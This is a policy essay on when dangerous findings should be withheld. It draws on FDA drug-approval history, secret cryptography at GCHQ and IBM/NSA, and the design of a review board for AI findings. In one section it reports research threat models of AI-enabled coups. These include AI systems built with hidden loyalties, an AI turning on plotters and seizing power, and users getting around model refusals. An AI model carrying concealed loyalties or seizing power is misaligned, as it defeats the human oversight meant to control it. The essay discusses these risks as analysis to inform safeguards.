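Drug regulators withhold products rather than knowledge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from selling a pill even if anyone can read how it works. But drug regulators too can err by releasing a treatment too early or too late. Researchers have spent fifty years trying to measure the harm from each error, while nobody has comparable figures for nuclear secrets or bird-flu papers.

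### Why regulators fear one error more

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought its maker had not tested it properly. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for her refusal. Seidman notes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that American doctors had still given thalidomide to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

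Officials get little credit for approving a good drug a year early. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market foundation FEE, describes the victims of delay as filling an "invisible graveyard", while newspapers name the victims of a bad drug. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues worry more about hasty approvals, but they agree that a rejection carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation than an approval. A rejection often just sends the company back to do more work.

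This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, but doesn't prove that they are. Companies and patients' groups push the other way.

### What the 1962 law cost

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed them to sell it unless the agency objected within 60 days. After thalidomide, Congress also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. One company's applications grew from 27 pages in 1938 to about 72,000 in 1968.

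In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. He estimated that the law had cut the number of new chemical compounds reaching American patients from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain, so a worldwide shortage of new ideas could not explain the whole drop.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned it didn't work. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $350–450 million through lost drugs, lost information and weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent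 to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is its assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. If doctors kept prescribing useless drugs, demand would hold up and Peltzman would have counted waste as benefit. As a second check, he looked at drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective. These drugs lost market share over time, which suggests some learning, and they made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.

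His comparison of safety was much more speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. The fall in new drugs is well established, but how much this harmed people's health is not.

### Faster reviews after 1992

By the 1980s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about which drugs it rejected. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews of important new drugs within six months and, at first, nine out of ten reviews of others within twelve.

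Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the law and its renewal. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that getting drugs sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs cut this gain by at most 56,000 years, even assuming that the law had caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

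Carpenter and his co-authors asked more narrowly whether the deadlines themselves led to mistakes. They studied the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once deadlines applied, the FDA became about eight times as likely to approve an important new drug in the sixth month of review as in the fourth, and the approval rate dropped sharply after the deadline. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind.

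Those ratios rest on few cases. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes an earlier study by Carpenter's group, in which 14 of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 7 of the other 216. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and show that two more months would have made the difference.

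The FDA disputed the result. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures also showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the later study's data and accounted for other likely causes, and the link disappeared. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer. The deadlines clearly affected the timing of officials' decisions, but whether they made those decisions worse remains open.

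### How the best standard of proof depends on the disease

An FDA lawyer once told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. The FDA did later approve it for a complication of leprosy and then for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

The usual statistical standard is less flexible. A trial normally has to produce a result so good that a useless drug would match it by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least total harm. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

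In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) score harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Using national health statistics, they give pancreatic cancer a score of 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of treatment 0.07. Rejecting a drug that works against pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful, per patient, as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is slightly more harmful than rejecting one that works.

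Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't. Each trial gives the drug to 1,027 patients and a placebo to another 1,027, the best size for pancreatic cancer in the 2015 paper. The paper's formulas then give the following results, where total harm is the number of each error multiplied by its score:

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Total harm, pancreatic cancer | Total harm, prostate cancer |
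|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 19 | 14 | 1 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The lenient threshold lets through about 25 more useless drugs. It still cuts the total harm by about four-fifths for pancreatic cancer, because it saves 18 drugs that work, but it roughly doubles the harm for prostate cancer. Prostate patients also lose less by waiting, so a larger trial is worthwhile. With 2,414 patients in each group, the FDA could set the threshold at 1.2% and still reject fewer than 2% of the drugs that work.

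These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 2015 paper assumes that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If the figure for pancreatic cancer were 60%, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, so whoever chooses that estimate largely decides the outcome. The calculation also uses the same side-effect score for every drug and leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on drugs that don't work.

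UCLA Anderson Review explains that the FDA already accepts more risk for seriously ill people who have run out of options. But it does so by discretion, which is harder for outsiders to check than a published formula. In January 2026, the agency issued draft guidance on trials that formally use earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first design method listed in the guidance still works by limiting the rate of false approvals.

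### Deadlines that work and deadlines that don't

In 1984 Congress told the FDA to decide on generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing drugs, within 180 days. It set no penalty for missing the deadline, and by 2015 the median wait was 42 months, according to Mulligan. The deadlines set in 1992 worked much better because the agency stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them. A drug still needed approval after a missed deadline, whereas under the 1938 law it could go on sale if officials did nothing for 60 days.

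The fees make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. A board that reviewed AI findings would have the same problem if AI companies paid for faster decisions.

### What patients won, and what a court refused

AIDS patients did the most to draw attention to the harm caused by delay. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters, many from the campaign group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. That month the agency announced a faster route to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The following year, patients who could not join a trial of the AIDS drug didanosine began to receive it before it was approved. Activists who had taught themselves the science also won seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials.

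AIDS activists did not always want faster approval. In 1994 some of them urged the FDA not to rush the approval of the AIDS drug saquinavir, arguing that doctors would be left without good evidence on how to use it. Patients who see the data can evidently worry about approving drugs too soon as well as too slowly.

The FDA now often includes patient representatives on its advisory committees, groups of outside experts who discuss drugs in public and vote on the evidence. Montazerhodjat and Lo would go further and have a board of patients estimate how harmful each type of error is. Officials would use those estimates but still make the final decision, so that no group could exploit the system.

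Some patients wanted the right to decide for themselves whether to take experimental drugs. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after failing to obtain an experimental drug that the FDA later approved for her type of cancer. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued for access to drugs that had passed the first stage of human testing. A panel of three appeal judges ruled for the group two to one in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision eight to two in August 2007, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. The full court held that the Constitution gives terminally ill patients no fundamental right to experimental drugs, and that elected officials should weigh the risks and benefits.

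In 2018 Congress let such patients ask companies directly, without the FDA's permission, but companies can refuse.

### Aducanumab

The FDA can also lean too far towards a company. Biogen stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It then reanalysed the data and found a small benefit in one trial but not in the other. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, though many had no symptoms.

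In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, reasoning that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients, although it had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid in that way. Three members of the committee resigned after the approval.

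Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. In 2022, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and found that the two had worked together on a briefing document for the committee. This looks like regulatory capture, although many officials may have sincerely wanted to give desperate patients something. The Alzheimer's Association, a patients' group that had received money from Biogen, campaigned for approval, so reserving a seat for a patient representative does not guarantee that the person in it will be independent.

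The FDA still approved the drug, but its advisers had voted in public, so everyone could see that it had overruled them. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

### A cure that shares its method with a weapon

In the earlier example of a childhood cure that shares its method with a weapon, a board could use the same kind of health statistics that Montazerhodjat and Lo used to estimate what the children lose by waiting. It could also accept weaker evidence of safety for a deadly disease than for a mild one, and it could face a penalty for deciding late.

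The danger is harder to measure. A dying patient can accept the risk of a drug's side effects, which harm only the people who take it, but she can't accept the risk of an attack on behalf of strangers. Patients' representatives could therefore speak with authority about the harm of delay, but not about the whole decision. The FDA also learns from its mistakes, because it approves dozens of drugs a year and can withdraw the bad ones. A board might see only a few such cures in a decade, and could not withdraw a method once it had spread.

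The board could release a product while withholding the knowledge behind it, an option drug regulators rarely need. Hospitals could give children the treatment while the manufacturer kept the method secret. This would work only if a skilled laboratory could not deduce the method from a stolen dose. The FDA's reviewers would still have to see the method to judge whether the treatment was safe. If officials then overruled advisers who had met in private, outsiders would find it much harder to tell why than they did with aducanumab.

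## How access to withheld findings becomes power

A body that withholds a discovery can often still use it, whereas a drug regulator gains little from the pills it refuses to approve. The laboratory that made the discovery still knows it, and the government that oversees the laboratory may know it too. If a board withheld the childhood cure in the earlier example, the children would go untreated while a few officials and engineers knew how to get a lethal substance past the human body's defences.

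### Four routes to power

People who know a withheld finding can use it against rivals, profit from it, speed up their own research with it, or decide who else learns it.

A government that knows of a secret weakness in encryption can read its rivals' messages, and a company could read a competitor's bids. This works only until the victims learn of the weakness.

Anyone who knew of the December 2026 encryption warning before bitcoin fell could have profited quickly. Profit can also come from slower, less suspicious purchases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how countries or companies with the best AI could buy up rare minerals or sites for power stations before others saw their value. If a company's AI found a much better battery that needed an obscure metal, the company could buy the mines before announcing the battery, and it would still own the mines after the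 secret came out.

A finding that speeds up research can also give its holder a lasting lead. Suppose a laboratory's AI discovers a method that makes its research 50% faster, and the laboratory keeps the method secret for a year. In that year it does 18 months' work while its rivals do 12. If the rivals then learn the method, they need four more months to reach the point where the laboratory was at the end of the year, and the laboratory keeps advancing during those months. The lead grows if the laboratory makes another such discovery in the meantime.

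Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days first. Outsiders could then do research with the same model before its developer used it to get further ahead.

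An organization that holds a finding gains power by deciding who else learns it, even if it never uses the finding. Anthropic had this power when it chose the members of Project Glasswing, and the US government has it when it approves trusted partners. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues that a country that cannot defend its own networks without an American company's permission is not fully sovereign.

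Government agencies can become dependent in the same way. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the leading models thoroughly. Other departments therefore have to rely on the NSA's account of a model's dangers and can do little to check it.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armies struggled to distribute enough keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wondered whether people could exchange secret messages without sharing a key first. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came to him in bed one night. In January 1970 he showed in a classified paper that this was possible in theory.

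Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found another method. These techniques, now called public-key cryptography, protect most online payments.

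GCHQ did little with its discoveries in nonsecret encryption. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, it told allied intelligence agencies but decided that the method was too expensive to use on the computers of the time. Schneier (1998) thinks the British never understood its significance (*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Soldiers communicate through a chain of command and seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas businesses do so constantly. The inventors also missed digital signatures, which became one of the main uses of the technique.

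Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the same idea publicly in June 1976. That July, Ellis wrote in another classified paper that the two Americans had little idea how to make it work, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre. They had a working method a month later. Even Ellis, who knew the subject best, had badly misjudged how soon outsiders would catch up.

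In October 1976 an NSA official recorded that the idea of public-key cryptography was no longer secret, but GCHQ did not disclose its own earlier work on it until December 1997. James Ellis of GCHQ, who died a few weeks before the announcement, explained that cryptographers normally reveal old work only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit.

The intelligence agencies had gained more from other people's ignorance than from using the method themselves. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that better commercial encryption would make foreign messages harder to read, and that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as outsiders learned more. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully anyway. The public probably lost little from the original secrecy, since outsiders found a practical method within four years and few people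 had computers that could run it.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

In the early 1970s IBM engineers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the engineers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then compares the encrypted versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

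In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explains how his team designed the cipher to resist this attack. Breaking the finished cipher this way would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, far more than the attacker could expect to get a bank's machine to encrypt. The public could therefore benefit from the finding without knowing about it.

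After talks with the NSA, the IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) did not publish the reasons for its design, because publishing them would have revealed an attack called differential cryptanalysis and weakened America's advantage in cryptography. This secrecy made people suspect that the designers had hidden a deliberate weakness in DES.

Other designers kept building ciphers without knowing that their designs had to resist this attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began investigating it in 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) showed that the attack worked against versions of several other ciphers, including FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT. It also showed that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, so an engineer who tried to improve DES could easily have made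 it worse.

Anyone who knew the attack could have used it against those ciphers for years. Coppersmith does not discuss whether the NSA did. He told Biham and Shamir about IBM's earlier discovery only after they had published their own, and he refused to say whether it was the strongest attack his team knew.

### How long the advantage lasts

| Finding | Discovered in secret | Published by outsiders | Acknowledged by the first discoverers | Years before outsiders published |
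|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | About 6½ |
| Cocks's practical method | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | About 3½ |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 1992 | About 16 |

GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but it and its allies had an advantage over outsiders for only the first three and a half. For differential cryptanalysis, the advantage lasted for most of the period of secrecy.

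These cases may understate how long secrets can last, because historians can study only the secrets that came out. But few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1974, whereas many now have access to capable AI models. In 2026, two teams using different companies' models found attacks on HAWK. Withholding a finding made by AI may therefore give an advantage for months instead of years.

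A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI improved extremely fast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that such a lead could then separate systems of roughly human ability from vastly superior ones. Whoever was ahead might develop weapons that rivals could not resist. If progress were steadier, the lead would matter much less.

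### Could a small group seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that exclusive access to advanced AI could let a small group take over a country. A coup normally needs the help of soldiers and officials, and it fails if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

The researchers identify three sources of danger. Developers might build AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law. They might give the systems loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that surpasses humans in skills such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development.

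A withheld finding could help a coup directly. If an army relied on automated weapons, someone who knew of an unreported flaw in their software might disable or take over many of them at once. But most findings would not be nearly enough on their own. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, for example, but could not have used it to overthrow a government. The risk is much greater with a body that controls the AI itself and can keep asking it for new findings.

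Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists uneven access to the best models among the main ways this could happen. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers, told Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not restrain people who have vast numbers of fast AI workers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, one expert raised a similar concern that poorer countries could not react as quickly as those with the most advanced systems.

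Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. The US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president gives up. The council is supposed to oversee the company, but it depends on the company's software to understand what is happening. A board that relied on a developer's AI to explain that developer's findings would have the same weakness.

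### Who would notice

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to Hadshar. A comparable project run mostly by AI might need only a few dozen, which would leave far fewer people who could refuse to take part or warn outsiders. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny, since independent researchers cannot test a model for hidden loyalties without access to it, and legislators cannot ask about capabilities they do not know exist.

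Even the remaining employees may not know enough to raise the alarm. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) compares AI companies with the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. It describes how companies can influence which risks get studied, who sees the results, whether people believe them, and whether managers acknowledge them. Its suggested remedies include protecting whistleblowers and limiting what companies can treat as confidential.

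Critics can reasonably object that this chain of events is far from certain. Hadshar herself notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that people who hold power today will fight to keep it. AI may also improve too slowly for one developer to get far ahead.

Plotters would also have to trust the AI they used. If it did not reliably pursue their goals, it might turn on them, and Hadshar thinks this could deter some people. But according to a reply in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, an attempted coup could make it easier for such a system to seize power, because the plotters could not easily use people to control it.

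### The case for a few supervised holders

Giving more people access reduces any one group's advantage, but it also gives more people the chance to do harm. Suppose five closely supervised organizations each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 1% chance of misusing or leaking it. The chance that at least one does so is about 5%. If 1,000 organizations know the method, the chance is about 63%, even if each is only a tenth as likely to misuse or leak it. A small group of holders is much safer when one careless or malicious person could release the weapon.

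Some people who work on the most advanced models also oppose releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports their concerns, drawing on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. Patel's rule would also conflict with keeping particular findings secret, since anyone with access to a public model could ask it the questions that led to them. The developer could train the model to refuse, but some users would probably get around the refusals.

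*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving most of the largest and riskiest training runs into a single project led by the United States and its allies. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, reducing the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. But a sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety to beat competitors. Hadshar agrees, but warns that competing to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

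Rediscovery may also limit the danger from a monopoly. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that other companies' models, and eventually openly available ones, will match Claude Mythos Preview. If that happens quickly, no single holder can dominate for long, but secrecy also protects the public only briefly. The hardest case is a finding that others are unlikely to make for ten years, because keeping it secret protects the public for longer but also gives the holder that time to exploit it.

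### When a few holders are safer

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold the decision-makers accountable and contest their decisions. Wider access is usually better when people can protect themselves once they know of a danger, for example by replacing a weak cipher, but a small group of holders is better when one attacker could kill thousands and no defence exists.

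Even then, the case for secrecy depends on what the holders may do with the finding. IBM used its secret to protect everyone who relied on DES, without harming outsiders. Using the same secret to read messages sent with weaker ciphers would have given the holder a reason to keep other people vulnerable. Allowing holders to build defences but not exploit the finding removes much of that temptation, provided someone can check that they comply. An army or intelligence agency would be the hardest to check because its work is secret.

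Hadshar suggests sharing the best AI capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Sharing with several parties would restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes, but only if their interests differ. Five agencies of the same government might all benefit from keeping a finding secret, as might a company and its investors. Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight could stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Someone outside the government therefore needs to be able to check how officials use the company findings they inspect.

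## Designing a board for AI findings

A board for AI findings would need members who can understand a dangerous discovery but gain nothing from keeping it secret. Few people meet both requirements, because many experts on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and many weapons experts work for governments that might want to use what the board withholds.

### Who appoints the members

A government that appoints the board can give its members legal powers and security clearances, and in a democracy voters can remove the government. But officials who want to use a finding can choose members who will keep it secret for them. If AI companies appoint the board, the members will understand the technology, but they will be judging their employers or their employers' rivals.

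Associations of doctors, cryptographers and engineers could suggest members for a board on AI findings, as professional associations did for the Assassination Records Review Board. These associations are further removed from governments and AI companies, but professions also have interests of their own. In 2012, for example, virologists helped decide whether to publish bird-flu research from their own field.

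Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organizations, has suggested a standing pool of experts to advise on difficult publication decisions. The pool would include security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers, who are used to imagining how things go wrong. A coordinator would choose a suitable group for each case and require its members to keep it confidential. The weakness of this design is that the coordinator can steer the result by choosing the members.

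Drawing names by lot removes that power. If one in five people in a large pool secretly favours a company, there is about a 3% chance that they fill at least four of seven seats, and a 79% chance that they fill at least one. A lottery therefore protects a board that decides by majority much better than one on which a single member can block a release. Ordinary citizens who pass a security check could be drawn in the same way, since the Cambridge board showed that lay people can follow difficult science.

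A board whose members are chosen in different ways looks safest. On a board of seven, the government might appoint two members and professional associations three, with two citizens drawn by lot. No single appointing body would then control a majority.

### National or international

A national board can order laboratories in its own country, but not abroad, to withhold a finding, and courts can punish anyone who leaks it. Foreigners who would suffer from the board's mistakes have no say in its decisions. An international board could represent more of them, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions. American export rules might require a licence just to show a finding to a foreign board member.

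National boards could instead apply a common standard and reserve some seats for foreign members. They could also tell one another when they withhold a finding, naming its broad field, so that two boards do not give conflicting orders about the same discovery. This would work only if the countries with the leading AI companies took part, and their intelligence agencies would probably resist sharing the most useful findings.

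### How many objections should block a finding

In a hypothetical board of seven, each reviewer judges findings independently, wrongly objecting to 10% of safe ones and correctly objecting to 70% of dangerous ones. If one objection is enough to withhold a finding, the board releases only those that all seven reviewers accept. They would all accept a safe finding 48% of the time (0.9⁷), so the board would block 52% of safe findings. It would release about 0.02% of dangerous ones (0.3⁷).

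Requiring more objections reverses the balance:

| Objections needed to withhold | Safe findings blocked | Dangerous findings released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.3% | 12.6% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous findings are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 1% of findings are dangerous. For every 4,000 findings it reviews, a board that withholds a finding after two objections instead of three blocks about 490 more safe findings and releases one fewer dangerous one. The stricter rule is better only if a wrongful release does at least about 500 times as much harm as a wrongful withholding. That may be true of a method for making a pandemic virus, but probably not of a software flaw that a company can patch in a week, so a board could set different thresholds for different fields.

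All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is not true of a captured board. Suppose three of the seven members always vote as an AI company wishes. If the company wants to hide a safe but embarrassing finding, it needs only one mistaken objection from the four honest members to get a majority, and the chance of a wrongful withholding rises from 0.3% to 34%. If the company wants to publish a dangerous finding, all four honest members must object to stop it, and the chance of a wrongful release rises from 12.6% to 76%.

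Honest reviewers can lose their independence too. If all seven rely on the same briefing and always reach the same conclusion, they do no better than one reviewer, blocking 10% of safe findings and releasing 30% of dangerous ones under any voting rule. A board can reduce this problem by having members record their judgements before discussing the finding, and by taking evidence from people who did not work on it.

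### Releasing part of a finding

A board can choose options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "knowledge-control regime" for an arrangement that settles who may see, use and share a piece of knowledge. Shevlane applied the idea to AI research in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drawing on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. One case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, starting with the least capable version. Staged release depended on other researchers not releasing an equivalent first, and an undergraduate soon set out to reproduce the model.

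OpenAI instead kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let people use it through an online interface, so the company could watch for misuse and withdraw access. A board could do something similar with some findings. For example, a hospital could submit the details of its equipment and learn whether a secret weakness affected it, without learning how the attack worked. The board would have to limit the number of questions, because an attacker who could test thousands of systems might work out the method from the answers.

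Partnership on AI describes several ways to publish later or in part. Each has a different weakness when a board applies it to an AI finding:

| Option | When publication happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | When defences are ready | The board can keep saying that they aren't |
| Timed release | On a date announced in advance | The date may arrive before the defences do |
| Staged release | One part at a time | Readers may deduce the remaining parts |
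| Evented release | After a set event, such as a rival coming close to the same result | Someone has to notice the event |
| Periodic evaluation | Only if a scheduled review favours it | Reviewers can keep postponing |

Trusted researchers could also see the finding before the public does, by invitation or on request. Partnership on AI points out that it is often unclear whom to tell. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maker, who can fix it, but a method for faking video exploits human eyesight, which nobody can fix, and anyone can claim to be working on detecting fakes.

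### Proving that a finding exists

Outsiders have to take a secret finding's existence on trust. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes remove that need by showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example in which a program adds two hidden numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and that the total was 5, but someone who checks it cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

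Google used a proof of this kind in March 2026, when it disclosed that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than previously estimated. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The researchers published this figure so that people could plan their defences, but withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the calculation. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says that Google consulted the US government first, and urges other research teams to disclose in the same way.

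The proof worked as follows:

1. Google wrote a public program that simulates a circuit, checks its answers and counts its operations.
2. It ran the program on each secret circuit with 9,024 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Other software produced a short proof that the program had run correctly, and that the circuit had passed every test within the stated cost.
4. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

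The test covered one critical step of the attack, so the cost of the whole attack still rested on further calculation.

Two and a half weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof for a circuit that supposedly did better than Google's on every measure. The forgery exploited mistakes in Google's checking program and passed as genuine. Google fixed the mistakes, which did not affect its scientific results. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in the software rather than the scientists.

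The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits on 1 June that needed similar resources. Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team's earlier papers on a different quantum algorithm had already described the key technique. Schrottenloher read those papers and worked out the rest. A board that withholds a paper therefore also needs to know what the same team has already published.

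Gidney now thinks Google should simply have published the circuits. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies can also learn from the proof whom to threaten. These are good reasons against a public proof in a field where others have most of what they need to find the solution. They matter less if the board shows the proof only to a few outside reviewers, who could confirm that a company or agency was not inventing a threat.

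This method is useful only when a computer can check the finding. No program can confirm that a virus would spread among people or that a drug would cure them. Even a perfect proof would show only that the finding is real, and the board would still have to judge whether the danger outweighs the benefit.

Partnership on AI worries that a researcher who withholds a discovery may lose the credit for it. To protect her claim, she could publish a digital fingerprint of her paper, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered a word. When the board releases the paper, readers can compute the fingerprint again and, if it matches, confirm that she had the result years earlier.

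### A public log

The board could publish a yearly log of how many findings it had withheld in each field, along with the total it reviewed. Readers would need the total because withholding 12 findings out of 15 suggests a much more restrictive board than withholding 12 out of 4,000. The log could also give the number of withheld findings released since the last report, how long the oldest remaining one had been withheld, and how often the members disagreed.

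Even yearly totals can draw rivals' attention, for example if the entry for cryptography rises from zero to one. Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily increase the number of people working on a quantum computing problem a hundredfold. For such fields, the board could use a broader heading, such as computing, or report "fewer than five". It could also publish a fingerprint of its full records each year, so an auditor could later detect whether anyone had deleted an entry.

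### Decisions that lapse

If a board releases 2% of the findings it still withholds each year, 60% (0.98²⁵) remain secret after 25 years. If each decision expires after five years unless the board renews it, and the board renews 60% each time, 8% (0.6⁵) remain secret after the same period.

Most of that difference comes from the rate of renewal. A board that renewed 95% of its decisions every five years would still be withholding 77% of the findings after 25 years. If it lifted restrictions as rarely as American agencies lift patent secrecy orders, it would still be withholding 93%.

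Letting secrecy lapse regularly unless it is renewed works well with a cautious voting rule. Suppose one objection from seven reviewers is enough to withhold a finding, and every five years a new group of seven votes on renewal by the same rule. The first vote blocks 52% of safe findings, but after five renewal votes only 4% of those are still secret, and about 0.1% of dangerous findings have been released. If renewal needed a majority, 49% of the dangerous findings would have been released, because the reviewers could miss the danger at any of the five votes.

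A new group that reads the old group's file may repeat its mistakes, so it should see the evidence before it sees the earlier decision.

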